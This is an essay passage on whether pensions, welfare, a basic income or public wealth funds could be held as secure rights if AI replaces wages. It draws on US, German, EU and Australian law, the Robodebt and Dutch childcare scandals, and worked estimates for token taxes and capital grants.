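In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision to stop Nestor's pension by five votes to four, holding that workers have no "accrued property right" to Social Security. A private annuity is a contract, and the buyer's premiums entitle them to an income. By contrast, a Social Security pension depends on the worker's record of earnings, not on how much tax the worker paid, and Congress had expressly kept the right to change or repeal any part of the scheme. The Constitution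 forbids only a cut that is "patently arbitrary" and has no rational justification. The Court found a justification in Nestor's case because pensioners' spending supports the economy, and he would be spending his pension abroad. In 1971 the Court relied on *Flemming* to uphold a law that reduced disabled workers' benefits if they also received workers' compensation.

Almost any cut would pass that test, including one made to free money for something more productive. If wages disappeared, pensions could also fall without a vote in Congress, because a tax on wages pays for most Social Security pensions. Social Security's trustees expect its reserve to run out in the early 2030s, after which current law limits payments to the money coming in. If wages then fell by half, pensions would fall sharply unless Congress found another source of money. The bookkeeper would at least have a record of past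 earnings, but her daughter, if she never had a job, would earn no retirement pension of her own and would have to rely on means-tested help.

Ten years after *Flemming*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave people on welfare a different kind of protection in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City gave recipients seven days' notice before it cut them off and let them object in writing, but they could not appear before the official who decided. The Court held that welfare is a legal entitlement for anyone who qualifies, so the state must hold a fair hearing before stopping it, because someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on during an appeal. At the hearing, recipients may speak for themselves and question witnesses, and the official must be impartial. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to extend this rule to disability benefits, which the government may stop before holding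 an oral hearing.

A hearing helps someone whom officials wrongly judged ineligible, but it does not protect anyone from a change in the rules. Many of the families in *Goldberg* received money from a federal programme that Congress abolished in 1996. The law that replaced the programme states that no individual or family is entitled to assistance under it.

#### Reich's new property

The legal scholar Charles Reich had asked for more than hearings in *The New Property* (Reich, 1964). He noted that government spending reached $165 billion in 1961, compared with $416 billion in personal income. More and more people lived on pensions, public jobs, licences and contracts that officials could withdraw on their own terms. He quoted the framers' warning that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". In a footnote, he mentioned a committee that had just called for a guaranteed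 income for every American because it expected automation to transform the economy.

Reich wanted people to hold the benefits they lived on as a right. A government that withdrew a benefit for the public good, rather than because of the recipient's wrongdoing, might have to pay compensation. Resnik (2020), in *Constituting Security and Fairness*, describes how *Goldberg* turned parts of his argument into law, but the Court adopted the procedures without the compensation. Super (2013), in *A New New Property*, concludes that procedural rights have been largely ineffective, especially for people on low incomes, and therefore proposes that courts treat subsistence benefits as property under the Fifth Amendment, so that the government would have to pay for taking them.

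Suppose the state pays 100 million people $1,000 a month each, permanently. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, a permanent income of $12,000 a year is worth $300,000, so abolishing the scheme would require $30 trillion in compensation, or about a year's American output. No government would pay that. The same protection would also prevent governments from moving money from people who needed less to people who needed more, and the Court in *Flemming* wanted to keep that flexibility. A government could still tax the payments instead of cancelling them, as Congress has done with some Social Security benefits since 1984.

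American law is more effective at stopping a government from using benefits to punish individuals. Reich cites a 1963 case in which South Carolina refused unemployment pay to a Seventh-day Adventist who would not work on Saturdays. The Supreme Court ruled that the state could not make her choose between her religion and her benefits. The same principle should prevent a state from stopping the bookkeeper's payments because she campaigns for human-only pensions. To silence people like her by cutting their income, a government would have to find a neutral reason or cut everyone's income.

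### Constitutions and treaties that promise support

In February 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution requires the state to guarantee every needy person enough to survive and to take some part in social, cultural and political life. The court's *Standard benefits paid according to the Second Book of the Code* (2010) explains that this right follows from human dignity and the principle of the social state, and that legislators cannot abolish it. The constitution also forbids any amendment that would give up either principle, so the right is about as secure as a welfare right can be.

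The court was much less willing to say how much money the right is worth. The case concerned the rates set in 2005 of €345 a month for a single adult and €207 for a child under 14. The court objected to how the government had calculated these amounts, but did not find either plainly too low. Officials had deducted money for furs and gliders without checking whether poor households bought any, had left out education, and had set the children's rate without studying what children need. The court ordered legislators to redo the calculation by the end of the year. They did, and the rate for single adults, which had risen to €359 by the time of the ruling, went up by €5.

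The guarantee also covers only a minimum. The same court let the state abolish a tax-funded benefit that had paid unemployed people a percentage of their last salary (Federal Constitutional Court, *Elimination of unemployment assistance as of 1 January 2005 is constitutional*, 2010). A German bookkeeper could therefore count on food, heating and housing, but not on enough to keep paying her mortgage.

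Even a minimum income can come with conditions. On July 1, 2026, Germany replaced its basic benefit with a stricter one, from which the government hopes to save billions of euros, according to ntv's *Das Bürgergeld ist am Ende* (2026). Népszava's *Bekeményít Németország* (2026) reports that officials can now withdraw the payment completely in some cases, although the monthly amounts did not change. taz's *Grundsicherung löst Bürgergeld ab* (2026) reports that the Left party was considering a legal challenge. In 2019 the constitutional court had accepted limited penalties because they could help people back into work. It accepted total withdrawal only for people who refused a real job that would have supported them. That reasoning would no longer apply if there were no jobs, so the German right to a minimum income might become stronger in an automated economy.

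International law makes a similar promise, but with weaker enforcement. The main treaty on economic and social rights recognises everyone's right to social security. *General Comment No. 19* (2008), from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, interprets this to mean that a state may withdraw benefits only on reasonable grounds and after a fair procedure. It also sets a strong presumption against cutbacks and puts the burden of justifying them on the state. Each state has to act "to the maximum of its available resources", so a country that AI had made ten times richer would owe its people more.

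The committee can criticise a government but cannot make it pay. In 2008 the committee estimated that about 80 per cent of the world's people had no formal social security, more than thirty years after the treaty took effect. The United States never ratified the treaty and so has no obligations under it (editor's note to Seatzu, 2010, *The Right to Social Security under Article 9 of the International Covenant*).

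### When software decides who gets paid

An automated state would probably use machines to decide welfare claims. Australia tried a simple version from 2016, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Software compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual tax records, and billed them if the two did not match. It could raise about 20,000 cases a week, as many as staff had previously checked in a year.

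Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a yearly total. The software divided that total by 26, which produced wrong figures for anyone whose income varied. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, lost his job and then correctly claimed benefits for the other six. The software would spread his A$26,000 over the whole year, treat him as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight he was out of work, and bill him for benefits he had been entitled to. He would then have to find old payslips to prove the bill wrong.

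In 2019 the government conceded in court that such debts were unlawful. A federal judge later found that the government had wrongly demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money, paid A$112 million in a first settlement and agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law.

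Robodebt used no AI, and people chose the formula. Its victims had a right of appeal, and a few used it. From early 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging was unlawful. The government neither challenged those rulings nor applied them to anyone else, and because the tribunal did not publish such decisions, other people with the same problem never heard of them. A right to a hearing works badly when the error is in a rule that applies to hundreds of thousands of people and only a few of them appeal. Ending the scheme took a public test case and a class action.

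#### The right to a human decision in Europe

Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by a machine that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human review the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on the third exception, which requires the law to contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not say that these must include human review.

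Europe's courts have read Article 22 broadly. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A public agency therefore cannot escape the rule by having an official sign whatever the software recommends. Politicians have been moving to loosen the rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, a change that needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Britain, which kept the regulation after leaving the EU, passed a law in 2025 that permits most automated decisions as long as people can contest them and ask for a human to step in.

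How well a person can review a decision depends on what they know about it. The Dutch tax authority used software to pick out suspicious claims for childcare benefit, and officials then checked them by hand. Amnesty International found that those officials were not told why the software had flagged a family. The authority wrongly demanded money from tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

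AI could also help claimants. The judges in *Goldberg* required oral hearings partly because many recipients lacked the education to argue their case in writing. A chatbot can now write a competent appeal in a minute. If everyone who received a Robodebt letter had appealed, the scheme might not have lasted three years.

### Whether a basic income would set people against one another

A universal basic income avoids many of these errors because there is little to assess. Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, said in January 2026 that the country might need some form of it for people whose industries AI destroyed, though it was not government policy. But a basic income could still lead to the fight over shares that Duvenaud predicts. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, he compared the recipients to baby birds competing for food. He accepted that the total to be shared might grow very fast,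 but the recipients would do nothing to make it grow.

A small group would have the most to gain from such a fight. Suppose 1,000 people share $2 million a month equally, or $2,000 each, and a group of 100 persuades the government that its members deserve $3,000 each. That leaves $1,889 for each of the other 900 people. Each member of the group gains $1,000, while each outsider loses only $111 and has much less reason to campaign. The economist Mancur Olson used this kind of imbalance to explain why small lobbies often beat the general public.

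Duvenaud also worried about tolerance. People can easily put up with a neighbour's religion or hobbies when the neighbour pays for them. If the state pays for everyone, it has to decide which ways of life to support, and each group has a reason to argue that other groups deserve less.

The best reply is that a basic income can follow a rule that gives everyone the same amount, so that nobody can raise their own payment without raising everybody's. Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil money, first tried to favor long-standing residents. Its 1980 plan would have paid $50 for each year a person had lived in the state since 1959, so a newcomer would have got $50 and someone who had lived there throughout $1,050. The US Supreme Court struck this down as unfair to newcomers in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). Alaska then paid everyone $1,000, and its dividends have been equal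 ever since. Alaskans still argue about the dividend every year, but mostly about its size and what the state should spend on schools instead.

Strict equality is hard to maintain, however. A disabled person may need more than $2,000 a month to live as well as someone else does on $1,000, and once one group gets an exception, others can ask for one too. Welfare states already have this problem, and it has not destroyed tolerance in them. But people who lose out in disputes over benefits today can often make up the difference by working, and Duvenaud is right that the stakes would be higher without that option. He also thought it would be "a huge tragedy" if he persuaded people too early that they were in a zero-sum contest.

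### Who would qualify

Even with equal payments, a group can increase its share of the total by increasing its numbers. Duvenaud fears that natural selection would then favour whoever had the most children or copies, until everyone had to multiply just to keep their share. Wiblin thought a basic income would probably need limits on reproduction or on which new beings could claim it.

With human children, the problem would develop slowly. Suppose 1 per cent of the population doubles in number every 25 years and the rest stays the same size. After 100 years the group makes up 14 per cent of the population, and a fixed budget pays each person 13 per cent less than at the start. It takes 175 years for the group to become a majority, and by then each payment has fallen to 44 per cent of the original. If the budget grew by 1 per cent a year, each payment would by then be two and a half times the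 original. Duvenaud himself remarked that differences in birth rates hardly matter over 50 or perhaps 100 years.

The number of digital minds could double in minutes, so they would need a different rule. Shulman and Bostrom would require whoever creates a copy to provide for it in advance. Another approach is to fix the number of claims and let people pass them on. Someone who had ten children, or uploaded her mind and made ten copies, would then divide her own claim among them without reducing anyone else's.

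In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples by giving land and money to new companies, and each Native person alive on December 18, 1971 could receive 100 shares in one. Children born after that date could get shares only by inheritance or gift. This protected the original shareholders from dilution, but it split families into members and non-members. Congress later let the companies issue shares to the younger generation, and shareholders at several companies voted to do so. People evidently will accept smaller shares for the sake of their own children and grandchildren, though they might not do so for a stranger's copies.

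### Where the money could come from

Most governments rely heavily on taxes on work. *Position* gives a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that such taxes can raise as a share of national output:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit falls from 46 per cent of output when owners of capital get 40 per cent of income to less than 10 per cent when they get 90 per cent. A state that wanted to support people who have no wages would therefore have to tax something other than work, or own assets that produce income.

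#### Token taxes

*Position* recommends a surcharge on the tokens that AI models process, collected when an AI company sells them. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company would owe 10 cents for every $1 it charged a customer. (Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, suggested 3 per cent in 2025.) The money would go to the customer's country, so countries without an AI industry would get some of it. The firms that run the computers would check the token counts, because AI companies could under-report them. If that check failed, the government would charge a standard rate for the type of model, and as a last resort auditors would look inside the system.

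The design has a serious gap because, to avoid discouraging investment, it would tax only final consumers and not businesses that use AI to produce something else. The bookkeeper would pay the tax when she asked a chatbot for a recipe, but the hospital that had replaced her with an AI would pay nothing, and neither would Andon Labs for running Luna. Such a tax on household spending may be a sensible way to raise money while people still do most of the consuming, but it would do little to make employers pay for replacing workers. People who ran models on their own machines would also escape the tax, a problem that *Position* leaves for further research.

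To give each person $5,400 a year, a 10 per cent token tax would need taxable AI sales of $54,000 a head. In a country with an output of $90,000 a head, that is 60 per cent of everything produced. A 3 per cent tax would need sales of $180,000 a head, twice the country's output. A token tax could help to pay for benefits, but at rates close to these it could not replace taxes on wages.

#### Public wealth funds

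A state could instead own part of the economy and share out the income. In the same country, output is $90,000 a head. If capital earned 60 per cent of that, or $54,000, a public fund that owned 10 per cent of all capital would receive $5,400 a year for each person.

The bookkeeper's family of three would get $16,200 a year, or $1,350 a month, which is about a third of the $4,200 it needs. If AI doubled output and raised capital's share to 90 per cent, the same fund would pay $16,200 a person. The family would then get $4,050 a month and could nearly live on it. Unlike a tax on wages, the fund would bring in more as machines took over more of the work. (In practice it would have to reinvest some of its income to replace worn-out equipment and to keep its 10 per cent as the amount of capital grew.)

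Buying such a stake would cost a whole year's output. If investors expect a return of 6 per cent, capital that earns $54,000 per person is worth $900,000, so a tenth of it costs $90,000 per person. A government that set aside 2 per cent of output each year and reinvested the returns would need about 24 years to buy the stake, even if the economy did not grow in the meantime, and would pay no dividends until then.

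Norway and Alaska both built public funds from oil revenue. Norway's is worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, but it pays them nothing directly. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund each year through its ordinary budget, and a majority in parliament could change that. Alaska's constitution forbids legislators to spend the principal of its fund, but it doesn't protect the dividend paid to residents. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, reducing each payment from more than $2,000 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depends on the annual budget, like other state spending. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

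OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in growth from AI. It left open how to raise the initial money. Such a fund would give voters a reason to want AI companies to be profitable, so voters might become less willing to regulate those companies. That would benefit OpenAI, but OpenAI's interest in the fund is not a reason to reject it.

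#### Capital grants

The state could also give each person capital to own. The United States has begun to do this on a small scale under a law passed in 2025. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the accounts opened to contributions in July 2026. At a return of 6 per cent, $1,000 grows to about $2,850 in 18 years. Spending 4 per cent of that a year would then give the person $114. The grant would have to be $90,000 to provide $5,400 a year at a return of 6 per cent, the same as the public fund's cost per head.

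The advantage of a grant is that the recipient owns it. Britain gave children born from September 2002 an account, which for most families held at least £250. A new government ended the scheme for children born after the start of 2011 but left existing accounts in place. Sweden, by contrast, taxed company profits in the 1980s to buy shares for collective funds that trade unions largely controlled. Individual workers owned none of the shares, so nobody lost a personal account when a later government dissolved the funds in 1992.

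But owners can lose what they have. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply or handed them to fraudulent investment funds, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of Russian industry. Davidson suggests that people should be able to spend only the returns on what they own, which would prevent them from selling it cheaply but not from handing it to a fraudulent fund.

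| Scheme | Where the money comes from | What it takes to end it |
|---|---|---|
| UBI from general taxes | Taxes collected each year | An ordinary law, or no money in the budget |
| UBI from a token tax | A surcharge on AI sales to consumers | The same, or users who avoid the tax |
| Alaska's dividend | Returns on invested oil royalties | No money in the budget (spending the principal would take a constitutional amendment) |
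| Norway's fund | Returns on invested oil income | A vote in parliament |
| Capital grants | Taxes or a public fund, once for each person | An ordinary law for future grants, but compensation for taking existing ones |

Capital grants are the hardest to revoke once people have received them, at least while courts enforce property rights. If a later government stopped making grants, the bookkeeper's daughter would keep her account, but her children would get no grants of their own and would depend on whatever she had left to give them.
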